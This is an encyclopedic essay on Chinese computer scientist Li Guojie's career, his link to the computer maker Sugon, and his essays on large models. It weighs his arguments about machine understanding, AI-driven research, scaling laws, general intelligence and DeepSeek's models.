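# Li Guojie on ChatGPT, large models and the risks of AI

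## Li Guojie's career and his writing on AI

Li Guojie (李国杰, born 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist who spent most of his career designing supercomputers and running the institute that built them, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. He led it for more than a decade, founded the computer maker Sugon, and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, he has written essays for Chinese scientists and officials on large models, the very large neural networks behind such chatbots. He wants China to adopt AI quickly, but he doubts that bigger models and more computing power will be enough to reach its goals.

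His opinion is influential in China mainly because of the machines and institutions he built. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, chose him for its 2025 Life Achievement Award. CCF (2026) credited him with pioneering work on high-performance computers and general-purpose processors, and with bringing both to industry. He did not develop language models, and his essays on AI are surveys and opinion rather than reports of experiments.

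### From search problems to supercomputers

After graduating from Peking University in 1968, Li worked on a farm and in a transistor factory in Guizhou, then from 1973 in a computer factory in Hunan, according to Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Li Guojie* (2022). He returned to study in 1978, earned a master's degree in 1981 and completed his doctorate at Purdue University in the United States in 1985. After a postdoctoral stay at the University of Illinois, he joined the Institute of Computing Technology in 1987.

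His supervisor at Purdue was the computer scientist Benjamin Wah, and the two worked together on parallel search and computers for artificial intelligence. Purdue's alumni profile, *Dr. Guojie Li*, lists efficient search methods among his research contributions, along with a book he and Wah edited.

A delivery round shows why search is difficult. A van with 10 stops can visit them in about 3.6 million different orders, which a computer can check in a moment. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need 77 years. Computer scientists call this growth a combinatorial explosion, and extra hardware alone does very little to overcome it. A thousand such machines would cut the 77 years to four weeks, but five more stops would raise the time to roughly half a million years.

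One standard method, branch and bound, avoids most of the checking by arranging the possible answers as a tree, in which each branch fixes one more stop. Suppose the program has already found a complete route of 80 kilometres. If another choice of the first five stops already takes 85 kilometres, every route that starts that way will be longer than 80, so the program drops the whole branch. With 20 stops, this removes 1.3 trillion orders.

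Several processors can share this work by exploring different branches and exchanging the best complete route found so far. When one processor finds a shorter route, the others can discard more branches. But some processors run out of work early while others are overloaded, and a processor may search branches that a single machine would have skipped because it had already found a good route. In unlucky cases, adding processors even slows the search. Li has remained interested in such problems, and in *Intelligent Scientific Research (AI4R)*, Li (2024) makes combinatorial explosion the main target of AI-based research.

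Back in China, he turned to building parallel computers. In 1990 he became director of the new National Intelligent Computer Research and Development Center, where he guided the development of the Dawning-1. It won the Chinese Academy of Sciences' top award for science and technology progress in 1994. He was then chief designer of the Dawning 1000, a "massively parallel" system, which divides its work among many processors. He also directed the development of the Dawning-3000 of 2000, which could perform 400 billion arithmetic operations a second. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 1995.

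Accounts differ on when he became director of the Institute of Computing Technology. Purdue University and the Greater Bay Area Science Forum give 1999, while *Honorary College Master Guojie Li* (2023), a profile from SUAT, a university in Shenzhen, gives his term as 2000 to 2011. He has since served as the institute's chief scientist. He became president of the China Computer Federation in 2004 and is now its honorary president.

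### The tie to Sugon

Li founded Dawning Information Industry in 1995 to sell the machines that came out of this research. The company, now called Sugon in English and 中科曙光 for short in Chinese, went public in 2014. Li was still its chairman on 10 May 2024, according to the company's *2023 年年度股东大会决议公告* (2024). The Institute of Computing Technology then controlled the company through a holding company that owned about 16% of its shares.

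Both ties have since weakened. Li left the board within the next two years. 中科曙光's *第五届董事会第二十九次会议决议公告* (2026), the minutes of a board meeting on 13 April 2026, lists seven directors, and he is not among them. In May 2026 the company named its general manager, Li Jun (历军), as chairman, according to 中科曙光's *关于董事会完成换届选举及聘任高级管理人员、内部审计负责人、证券事务代表的公告* (2026). The institute's stake has fallen to 14.68%, and the company now considers that nobody controls it, according to 中科曙光's *关于控股股东、实际控制人变化的提示性公告* (2026).

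The connection matters because Sugon sells what Li writes about. The company describes regional AI computing centres as an important part of its infrastructure business in its accounts, which the China Securities Journal printed in July 2026 (中国证券报, 2026). In the same accounts, it values its stake in Hygon, which supplies the processors for Sugon's servers, at 7 billion yuan, more than three quarters of its long-term shareholdings.

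Li (2025), in *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战* ("Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology"), calls the shortage of computing power a problem that China must solve before AI can develop. He also praises a Sugon-led network that links supercomputing centres, with 280 service providers and more than 1,000 applications. The author's note lists his posts at the institute and the federation, but it should also have disclosed that he founded Sugon and still chaired it seven months before he submitted the article.

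That omission is no reason to dismiss what he says about computing, and parts of the same article do little to promote a company in this trade. Li reports that computing centres serving mainly businesses typically use only 10 to 15% of their capacity. He also doubts that small centres far apart can jointly train a very large model with present methods. His praise for particular Chinese suppliers deserves more caution than his technical points, which others can check.

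### His writing on AI

Li was writing for the federation's magazine, *Communications of the CCF* (CCCF), long before ChatGPT. The Institute of Computing Technology keeps a collection of his work, 中国科学院计算所's *李国杰文选*, which includes the editorial that launched the magazine, a call for China to innovate independently in computing. A separate list of his talks and articles, 中国科学院计算所's *最新学术报告及文章*, shows him writing about big data in CCCF by 2012. His later work on AI grew partly out of that interest:

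- **September 2012:** "The scientific value of big data research" (大数据研究的科学价值), in CCCF, for the federation's members.
- **December 2020:** "Data Science and Computing Intelligence", a co-authored review in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, which scientists and science policymakers read. It called for a "fifth paradigm" of research, to follow experiment, theory, computer simulation and the analysis of large data sets, and it came out of a conference that Li had initiated in November 2019.
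- **January 2024:** "AI4R: The Fifth Scientific Research Paradigm", in the same *Bulletin*, addressed to scientists in every field. Li also guided the special issue in which it appeared, as the journal's associate editor-in-chief.
- **2024:** "Big data and computation models" (大数据与计算模型), in the specialist journal *Big Data*.
- **January 2025:** "Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology", Li's invited review in the *Journal of Integration Technology*, for engineers and researchers.

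An essay on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek followed in 2025. In *李国杰院士拆解AI赛道三大核心命题* (2026), a July video for the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, Li doubted that the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, could produce true general intelligence by itself. He named trustworthy AI and computing systems made entirely in China as the priorities for now. The second is again close to Sugon's business, although he had left its board by then.

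### Large models in brief

One example can explain most of the terms in these essays. When a tenant asks ChatGPT to write to the landlord about broken heating, the request goes to a **large model**, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called **parameters**. GPT-3, a forerunner of the first ChatGPT model, had 175 billion of them. The program turns the tenant's words into numbers, runs these through the network and gets a probability for each possible next word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the letter is complete. Running a finished model this way is called **inference**.

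The parameters were set earlier, during **training**. A computer starts with random values and gives the network passages from an enormous collection of text. At each point it compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually train it further on examples of helpful answers. Li points out that the training text can take up a thousand times more storage than the parameters. The model therefore cannot store most of that text word for word, and it does not write the letter to the landlord by copying a stored one.

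Both stages consume **compute**, the amount of calculation a job takes. The tenant's letter needs very little, but a popular service answers a great many requests. Training needs a huge amount before the first user arrives. Li cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models from 2023. During training, the processors also have to exchange results constantly, with delays of a few thousandths of a second at most, so companies usually put them all on one site. Li's experience designing parallel computers is therefore relevant to AI, even if he has never trained a chatbot.

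The tenant can judge whether the letter is any good, but nobody, including the developers, can yet follow the calculation through billions of parameters and fully explain why the model preferred one phrase to another. A system whose results people can check but whose workings they cannot explain is a **black-box model**. Li compares the puzzle to the "clouds" over physics around 1900 that led to relativity and quantum mechanics, and he hopes it will lead to a new science of information. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because the physicists had an exact theory and knew which measurements contradicted it, while no theory of large models is exact enough to be tested in that way.

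The letter might also cite a section of the housing law that does not exist. A fluent but false statement like this is called a **hallucination**. A model trained on text tends to produce likely wording, and an invented section number can look as likely as a real one. The tenant could not tell from the letter's tone that the citation was wrong, and would have to look up the law to find the mistake.

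### A "rational promoter"

In the introduction to his 2025 review, Li asks his readers to join him as "rational promoters" of AI (理智的人工智能促进派), rather than stand by or try to hold the technology back. He writes that China must not miss its chance out of fear of losing control, but that AI is still at an early stage and lacks a basic theory.

This position sets him against three views. He argues that large networks have learned abilities no programmer put into them, while some scholars say that computers only carry out their programmers' instructions and that machine intelligence is therefore nonsense. He also disagrees with those who expect ever more computing power to be enough, because he thinks any technology that develops in a single direction eventually reaches its limit. Unlike those who want AI explained and proved safe before anyone uses it, Li would go ahead and watch the results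 as long as no great harm threatens, with firm rules on which kinds of autonomous AI nobody may build.

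## Whether large models understand, and what they can do for science

In an essay on AI for research published in January 2024, Li describes asking two chatbots in 2023 whether machines really have intelligence. ChatGPT answered that they do, of their own kind. Wenxin Yiyan, which the Chinese search company Baidu had launched that March, answered that the mainstream view is that they do not yet. Li attributes the difference to the training material each developer chose. He also suggests that Chinese and American scholars may think differently about machine intelligence, and that this may be the underlying reason China fell behind in large models.

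Two answers are weak evidence. A chatbot picks each word from several likely ones, so the same question can get a different answer the next day, and developers also adjust how a model talks about itself after its initial training. The suggestion about scholars deserves more thought, but it is hard to reconcile with Li's own history of the field. Neural networks were unpopular in America too, and he credits their success to a few researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on them for decades while most colleagues followed other methods. By that account, China needed room for a persistent minority to work on neural networks more than it needed most scholars to believe in them.

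Zhang Bo, honorary dean of Tsinghua University's AI institute, told a conference in July 2023 that ChatGPT was a step towards general intelligence, according to 文汇报 (2023), in *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”*. He had asked an early version for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the correct words, but it still made up words when he asked again on later occasions. He was nevertheless impressed by its range, because earlier AI systems did one task in one limited field. Zhang concluded that researchers must first work out what happens inside such models, whereas Li is willing to build on them in the meantime.

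### Guessing, scale and understanding

Li's case for machine intelligence starts from how a neural network gets its results. Unlike a conventional program, which follows fixed steps to the answer, a network guesses and then something checks the guess, so Li thinks "computer" is the wrong name for a machine that runs this way. During training, the check is the actual next word of the text. In research, it may be a laboratory experiment or a program that verifies proofs. When people chat with the finished model, which is how most of them encounter it, often only the reader checks the answer.

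Li borrows from the mathematician John von Neumann the idea of a complexity threshold, below which systems decay and above which they can keep developing and do very difficult things. He thinks networks with hundreds of billions of parameters may be close to the threshold for hard problems. He connects this with emergence, which he also finds in ant colonies and flocks of birds. In these groups, simple individuals follow local rules, and the group behaves in ways nobody would expect from one ant or bird. A large model's abilities are emergent in his sense because the model learned them rather than being programmed with them.

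This is the weakest step in the argument. Von Neumann was writing about machines that build other machines, and Li offers no way to measure where the threshold lies for a network. An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how people score it. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, it will get the whole number right in about 11% of cases. If its accuracy on each digit gradually rises to 95%, the score for whole numbers rises to 60%, although the model has crossed no threshold. Li does not need a threshold for his argument, however, only the plainer fact that large networks do things which small ones cannot and which nobody programmed.

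Li defines a machine as having some understanding of a set of symbols if it learns rules that map them to meanings, and he treats the ability to predict as the sign that it has succeeded. He points out that AI weather models may not grasp meteorological theory, yet they forecast better than conventional numerical models. He sees little reason to insist that machines understand in the way humans do, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly differently from birds.

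People can at least test for understanding of this kind, but the definition is very broad. A curve fitted to last year's tide measurements will predict tomorrow's high water, but nobody thinks the curve understands how the Moon causes tides. Li's other example, machine translation, is harder for him to defend. A program that turns Chinese into English maps symbols to other symbols, and people disagree about whether it ever grasps their meanings. The American philosopher John Searle raised this problem in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. People outside the room think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it.

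The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, argues that Plato's cave is the better comparison. Plato's prisoners see only shadows, but the shadows carry information about the things that cast them. Yuan's examples are sentences with the noun "table" and the adjective "hungry". Enough of these sentences record how people use tables and what hungry people do, and a model can build a rough picture of the world from them. Li argues similarly in his 2025 review, citing research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which suggests that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is better support than any definition, because if networks only shuffled symbols, there would be no reason for one trained on pictures to match one trained on text.

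A model could still have a good map of what hungry people do without ever being hungry. Li therefore separates understanding from self-consciousness, and he hopes the distinction will calm people's fear of AI. In *人工意识* (2025), the computer scientist Lin Zuoquan starts from the opposite intuition, that if machines now have intelligence comparable to ours, perhaps they should have comparable consciousness too. Li's position is logically stronger, since an ability to predict implies nothing about experience. But he has shown only that understanding can occur without consciousness, which leaves open whether a particular machine has both. The distinction also offers limited comfort, because a machine can do damage without being conscious. Li himself warns in *人工智能到底是一门什么学问？* (2025), an essay on what kind of discipline AI is, that a system with a badly chosen goal could carry out a harmful task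 very efficiently.

### The case that programs only follow instructions

The view that computers merely execute what people wrote, which Li most wants to refute, is stronger than he allows. Its defenders can grant that no programmer typed in the parameters. People still chose the network's design, the training text, the measure of error and the rule for reducing it, and the machine then applied that rule repeatedly. Running the same program on the same data from the same random starting values would produce the same parameters, apart from rounding differences. Everything in the model therefore comes from its program or from what people had already written.

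Song and Wang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT replace scientists?*, reach a related conclusion from the philosophy of science. They find that ChatGPT mostly reflects social consensus rather than emulating human intelligence, and that AI systems will need fundamental design changes. Song works in Massachusetts and Wang in Beijing, so such doubts are not unique to China.

This objection describes the steps correctly, but explaining where an ability came from does not settle whether the machine has it. A chess program also only follows its instructions, yet it beats the people who wrote them. They know every rule in it and still cannot say what it will play until they run it.

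Li has since moved somewhat closer to the sceptics. In the 2025 review he writes that large models predict from probability distributions and so imitate existing knowledge, without exploring new knowledge in an original way. He says people can form a hypothesis when data are missing or contradictory, and then test it by experiment. This view is hard to reconcile with the AI4R essay of a year earlier, which gives "machine conjecture" a key role in scientific discovery.

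The same review describes several views of what a large model might be. Mathematicians see it as a very flexible function with a huge number of inputs that training fits to data. Physicists compare it to a system settling into its state of lowest energy. Others call it a new silicon species. Li classed that idea as guess or faith in the review, and as science fiction by October 2025.

He gives most attention to compression, which he had called the essence of language models in *大数据与计算模型* (2024). The probability a model gives the next word determines how many bits a program needs to store it. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, while a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so better predictions produce a smaller file. The computer scientist Li Ming concludes from this that a compressor that reached the theoretical limit, the length of the shortest program that can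 reproduce the data, would probably be a general intelligence. But mathematicians have proved that no program can find that limit for all data, so nobody can build his perfect compressor. Describing a model as a curve is compatible with describing it as a compressor, because a trained network is a function and training it to predict text is a way of compressing text.

### AI4R and its three cases

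Li's name for research built on AI, AI4R or "AI for Research", extends the list of four paradigms, from experiment to data analysis, that the American computer scientist Jim Gray presented in January 2007. Gray's lecture hardly touched on AI, and Li adds it as the fifth. He prefers "research" to the more usual "AI for Science" because he wants to include engineering. The Chinese abstract of *智能化科研(AI4R)* lists six features:

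1. AI enters every stage of scientific, technical and engineering research.
2. Machine intelligence becomes part of the research, alongside human intelligence.
3. Researchers can deal with combinatorial explosions, the problem Li had worked on with Benjamin Wah.
4. Probability and statistics play a larger part, because many problems have no certain answer.
5. Disciplines work together as a matter of course, and the four older methods merge.
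6. Research depends more on large shared platforms built around large models.

The third feature matters most to him. By the estimates he cites, there are 10^60 candidate small-molecule drugs and perhaps 10^180 stable materials, far too many to test one by one. In each of his three success stories, a program solves a problem with a similarly vast number of possibilities without testing them all.

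AlphaFold 2, from the London company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, amino acids. Wang Fei-Yue and Miao Qinghai (2023) explain how in *人工智能驱动的科学研究新范式*. The program first looks up related sequences from other species. Where two positions tend to change together, they are probably linked in the folded protein. A neural network refines these clues about pairs while keeping the distances geometrically possible, and a further stage places the atoms. Li counts 214 million predicted structures from more than a million species. He adds that biologists can now trust such predictions without laboratory confirmation, but this claim goes too far. By October 2025 he was calling them guesses that help scientists build theories, and stressing that new drugs still need laborious testing.

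His second case is molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms move. Calculating the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics is accurate but extremely slow. The Deep Potential team of Chinese and American researchers trained a network to calculate the forces, which let them simulate 100 million atoms more than 1,000 times as efficiently as before. In 2022 Jia Weile, the first author of that work, simulated 17 billion atoms at a rate of 11.2 nanoseconds of simulated time a day, at which one microsecond would take three months.

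The third is "Enlightenment 1", a 32-bit processor that a program designed without human help in May 2022. The program produced 4 million logic gates, the elementary switches of a chip, in five hours, which Li says is a thousandth of the usual design time. A table of the correct outputs for a circuit with 64 inputs would need 18 billion billion rows. Chen Yunji's team at the Institute of Computing Technology found a branching diagram that describes such circuits far more briefly. The design also needed an accuracy of thirteen nines, or one error in ten trillion. Li says that neural networks cannot guarantee this, and the team did not rely on one.

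Li says he picked cases related to his own institute. Chen's team works there, Jia has since joined it, and its researchers had done strong work on protein structures before AlphaFold 2 appeared. So the three cases illustrate his idea but don't show how often AI succeeds in research, and he reports no failures. None of them is a chatbot-style large model, so his sixth feature has no example. In a later, wider survey, *Review of Landmark Achievements in AI for Science* (2025), Li argues that society may gain more by first using AI to advance science and then applying the new science than by putting today's AI straight into production and daily life.

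Other Chinese scholars use the phrase "fifth paradigm" for rather different things. For Wang and Miao, its core is a constant exchange between a real system and its virtual counterpart, with room for human values. They explain AlphaFold 2 chiefly by the biological knowledge its designers built in, while Li stresses the machine's guesses. They also recommend looking at open, decentralised groups of researchers, whereas Li wants China to concentrate its national strength on building new teams that join industry, universities, research and engineering. The mathematician Weinan E, one of the researchers behind Deep Potential, prefers the term "scientific intelligence" (科学智能), which Li finds too narrow.

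Later work ranges more widely. Yan Shijian and Yu Guoming (2024), in *智能方法作为"第五范式"*, treat AI as a medium that joins disciplines and strengthens the human researcher. *人工智能驱动的科研新范式及学科应用研究*, a study for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Bulletin*, examines the conditions under which the approach suits each discipline, which is more useful than asking whether AI counts as a fifth paradigm. These writers agree more on what to call the change than on how to explain it. Li now describes AI as being at a "pre-paradigm" stage, with many working methods but no agreed foundations.

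### Go, Turing machines and hard problems

Li uses the board game Go to show why computing power alone will not overcome a combinatorial explosion. A normal board has 19 lines each way and 361 points. Adding one line each way makes 400 points, 39 more, and each point can be empty, black or white. The number of arrangements therefore grows by a factor of 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18, and a program that searched them all would need that many times more computing power. Li says successful Go programs became strong by narrowing the search, and by his figure they have examined only about one position in 10^150.

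The arithmetic is right, and it rules out brute force. It is weaker evidence that computing power is secondary, because a Go program uses that power to play enormous numbers of games against itself, which is how it learns which moves its search can ignore.

Li then makes the much bolder claim that large models succeed because of a new model of computation, and that they solve "NP-hard" problems far more efficiently than a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an imaginary device, described by Alan Turing in 1936, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. It can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, more slowly but not hopelessly so. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". One example is whether there is a delivery route through 20 stops that is shorter than 80 kilometres.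 Checking a given route is quick, but finding one may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for the whole class.

The claim fails on these definitions. To solve an NP-hard problem efficiently in this sense, a method must be correct on every instance, including the worst, and large models don't guarantee this. Li's examples, language understanding and pattern recognition, generally have no exact answers. In his October 2025 essay, Li himself lists translation among the problems that have no agreed standard of correctness. Large models also run on ordinary computers, so a Turing machine can do whatever a network does quickly in comparable time by carrying out the same multiplications.

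In the 2025 review Li replies to the last of these objections. He grants that each step in a digital computer is a Turing computation, but he denies that learning as a whole is one. A Turing machine receives all its input at the start and its ability stays the same, whereas a learning system keeps receiving new data and changing the function it computes. This fairly describes a system that keeps learning from the world, but it does not produce the speed he needs. Once the training data are on disk, an engineer can treat the entire training run as one long computation with a fixed input, and a finished chatbot with fixed parameters is an even clearer case of Turing computation. Training does provide preparation, which developers do once and which benefits every later question.

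Li's October 2025 essay makes a more modest version of the argument, which holds up better. He writes that AI usually looks for a satisfactory answer to one particular instance of a problem, and can exploit whatever symmetry or pattern that instance has. He compares this with the nondeterministic Turing machine, a theoretical device that always guesses correctly if a correct guess exists and then only has to check it. A trained network supplies the guess instead, though it can be wrong. This explains why AI can be so useful on problems that remain hard in the worst case, and it requires no new theory of computation.

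Li was right that better algorithms can achieve what extra hardware cannot, but wrong to think that such gains require leaving Turing's model behind. Work on 3-SAT, a well-studied NP-hard problem, shows both. The task is to decide whether all the conditions on a list can hold together, where each condition offers three yes-or-no options and at least one of them must hold. With 100 yes-or-no choices, trying every combination could take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Years ago, researchers found methods whose running time grows roughly as 1.31^n for n choices, which is about half a trillion when n is 100. These methods cover the worst cases, run on ordinary computers and have only a negligible chance of missing a solution. It is still unknown whether NP-hard problems have truly fast algorithms, a question known as P versus NP.

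### Mathematics as a test

Li also had his highest hopes for AI in mathematics. His 2025 review points to AI-assisted progress on the statistics of elliptic curves, a family of equations important in number theory. This progress seems to him to support a forecast that AI would equal or overtake the best human mathematicians within ten years, which he attributes to the mathematician Terence Tao without giving a source.

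By then a program had already gone beyond the methods people gave it. Wang and Miao relate that in October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which learned by trial and reward to find faster ways of multiplying some matrices, or grids of numbers. But AlphaTensor was not a large language model, and multiplying matrices is a much narrower task than competing with the best mathematicians.

Mathematics also offers a way to test Li's remark that large models only imitate. If a model proves a statement that nobody has proved before, the proof cannot have been in its training data. The model may still have recombined known ideas, but human mathematicians do that too, so calling it imitation would not distinguish the model from them.

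Li's "guess and verify" describes such work well, though the check is stricter than he had in mind. He expected AI to give satisfactory answers that experience would confirm. Mathematicians can ask for the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and so be sure that a theorem is true before they understand why.

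## Scaling, general intelligence and China's strategy

Li prefers better algorithms to more hardware. This conflicts with the belief that has guided most large AI companies since 2020, that a bigger network trained on more text with more compute will be a better one. Chinese engineers half-jokingly call this 大力出奇迹, roughly "brute force works miracles", but the belief is based on careful measurements.

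### The case for scale

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that is higher the less probable the model found the actual next word. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute, and some of the curves held over a ten-million-fold range. For compute the formula was roughly

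L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. That is a modest gain, but a predictable one. A company could train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times as expensive before paying for it.

Ten months earlier, the computer scientist Richard Sutton had made a historical case for computing power in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. But more general methods, based on search and learning, improved as computers became faster and overtook those programs.

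In his 2025 review, Li says that Sutton once treated the scaling law as an axiom and now sees no future in reaching general intelligence through language models. But Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" came before the scaling law and did not recommend bigger language models. Sutton favoured machines that discover things for themselves, and anyone with that view may well doubt a chatbot that learns mainly from human writing. His doubts are evidence against one use of computing power, but they do not refute the essay's argument.

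### Why Li does not accept it as a law

Li (2025) set out his view in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Reflections on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek"), a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could reason at length. He argues that the scaling law is a generalisation from a few years of building large models, and that it lacks the countless successful tests behind Newton's laws. In his view, scientists should see it as a conjecture about where a technology is going, and investors as a bet on one route.

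The law's history supports him. The curves Kaplan's team found were real, but their advice to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters lasted two years. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow together. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute because it was trained on over four times as much text.

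Li's other objection is that steady gains in performance require exponential growth in model size, data and compute. By his figures, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 the number of parameters grew about 10-fold, the number of processors nearly 24-fold and total compute nearly 70-fold. OpenAI has not published these numbers for GPT-4, so they are outside estimates. Kaplan's formula supports Li's point, since it predicts that 70 times the compute would cut the loss by only 19% and that halving the loss would take a million times the compute.

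The formula cannot show how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by 19%. A small fall in loss can bring a big change in what people can use a model for, and Li's argument about cost leaves this out. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates in a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. Later researchers put GPT-4's rank lower, but the improvement was still large.

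In January 2024 Li had made the same objection more dramatically. If the compute used to train large models doubles every three months, it doubles 40 times in ten years, which multiplies it by about a trillion. He is right that this cannot happen. But the result depends heavily on the rate. Doubling every six months, which is closer to later estimates for the largest models, gives a factor of about a million in ten years and a thousand in five. The case for scaling also requires growth to continue only until the models are good enough, and that might take only five years.

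Li compares large models to airliners and processor clocks, whose speeds rose for decades and then levelled off. The processor comparison partly weakens his argument, because computers kept improving after clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, as chip makers put several processors on each chip. Something similar has happened with AI. Li's review notes that developers can also give a finished model more compute while it answers, so that it works through a problem at length before replying. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying that the question now is what to scale.

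Sutskever also warned that usable new training data were close to running out. Li considers this limit serious and is wary of making up the shortfall with text written by other models. He compares this to feeding cattle ground cattle bones, a practice that spread mad cow disease.

He nevertheless refuses to declare scaling finished. The review says scaling "may" have hit a ceiling but could also continue for some years, as Moore's law did long after people announced its end. The DeepSeek essay says there is no basis for calling scaling over, because the connections in the human brain are still at least a hundred times as complex as those in artificial networks. He writes that whether further growth is worth its cost depends on the results. This position is sensible, but the brain comparison adds little to it because nobody knows how many parameters one biological connection is worth.

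### What would count as general intelligence

OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Li says has no strict definition. His review gives three possible meanings. A general system might solve every problem people can solve, solve every problem a formal model such as a Turing machine can describe, or accept and try to solve any problem within the range of its senses.

Chatbots are already close to meeting the last of these standards for text and pictures, since it requires only an attempt. No machine can meet the Turing-machine standard, read literally. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, although the question is easy to describe. The date of AGI is interesting to debate only under the standard of human problem-solving.

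The DeepSeek essay adds that a general system should cope with situations its designers did not foresee, a test Li says many people prefer. He also wants the system to keep learning and to use common sense in the physical world, as people do. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as passing a law exam, can be easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as clearing a kitchen table.

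Li holds that generality is always relative to some range of conditions and will grow gradually rather than arrive with a single invention. This is hard to reconcile with his most definite forecast, in a January 2024 essay, that truly general AI would take at least 20 more years. A date means little without a clear threshold, and he did not specify in the essay which abilities he had in mind. By the end of 2024 he was advising readers not to worry much about when AGI might arrive.

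In *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, Li (2026) answers that it is not. The article appeared in CCF's magazine in August 2026, a month after the 21世纪经济报道 video in which he doubted that Transformers alone could produce true AGI. He prefers to aim for "trustworthy and usable AI" and more "bounded intelligence", and he proposes developing AGI in data centres and, in parallel, specialised AI.

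Boundaries make a system easier to trust. A hospital can test a program that only reads chest X-rays against thousands of known cases, but nobody can list everything a general assistant might be asked. However, specialised systems often fail on cases slightly outside their training, and Li wrote in 2024 that going back to the narrow expert systems of earlier decades would be hopeless. His two tracks depend on each other more than they seem to, because many of the best specialised systems now start from a general model.

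Other Chinese researchers are more confident about the present route. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says in a translated interview (Geopolitechs, *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*) that since 2018 people have found a path that works, by which he means Transformers that predict their output piece by piece, as chatbots do with words. His academy's model Emu3 handles images and video this way, as well as text, and its developers expect the method to extend to controlling robots. If it does, that would partly answer Li's complaint that language is not enough. Li's claim is also hard to test because of the word "alone", since companies already combine Transformers with search, software tools and learning by trial and error.

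### What DeepSeek did

Li sees DeepSeek and OpenAI as taking opposite routes to AGI. OpenAI goes from the general to the specialised by building the largest general model it can, then training smaller models for particular industries on the large model's answers, a step called distillation. DeepSeek, he says, goes from the specialised to the general by combining many small experts into one system. He compares this to the chip industry, which has swung between standard and custom chips about every ten years, and he thinks the two routes may eventually merge.

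The contrast does not fit how DeepSeek's models work. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each word. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one that is always active, and a routing step picks eight of the 256 for each word. Li describes the experts as specialists in separate fields, but DeepSeek trained them all together from the start on the same general text, and an expert may end up handling punctuation or a type of word rather than medicine or law. The company also distilled R1 into smaller models, the route Li attributes to OpenAI.

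His claim about cost is better supported. Using 37 billion parameters instead of 671 billion cuts the arithmetic for each word to about an eighteenth. The reduction is smaller when compared with an equally good conventional model, because parameters that are idle most of the time add less to a model's ability than ones in constant use. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, compared with the $78 million estimate for GPT-4 that Li cites elsewhere. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the processors.

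Li also says that V3's design cuts memory use to 5–13% of what other large models need. This can only be true of the working memory that holds the conversation so far, because the computers running V3 still have to store all 671 billion parameters, including those not in use.

His account of R1 needs a larger correction. He writes that it dropped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model learns from worked examples, and learned to reason directly through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. That is true of R1-Zero, an experimental model, but not of R1, the product that millions of people used. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% during training, but that its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, the company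 therefore began with several thousand worked examples and later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 more, with reinforcement learning after each stage.

GRPO, the method of rewarding answers, takes less computation than older methods because it compares the model's answers only with one another. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate how good each answer was. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematics a year before R1, not with R1 as Li writes.

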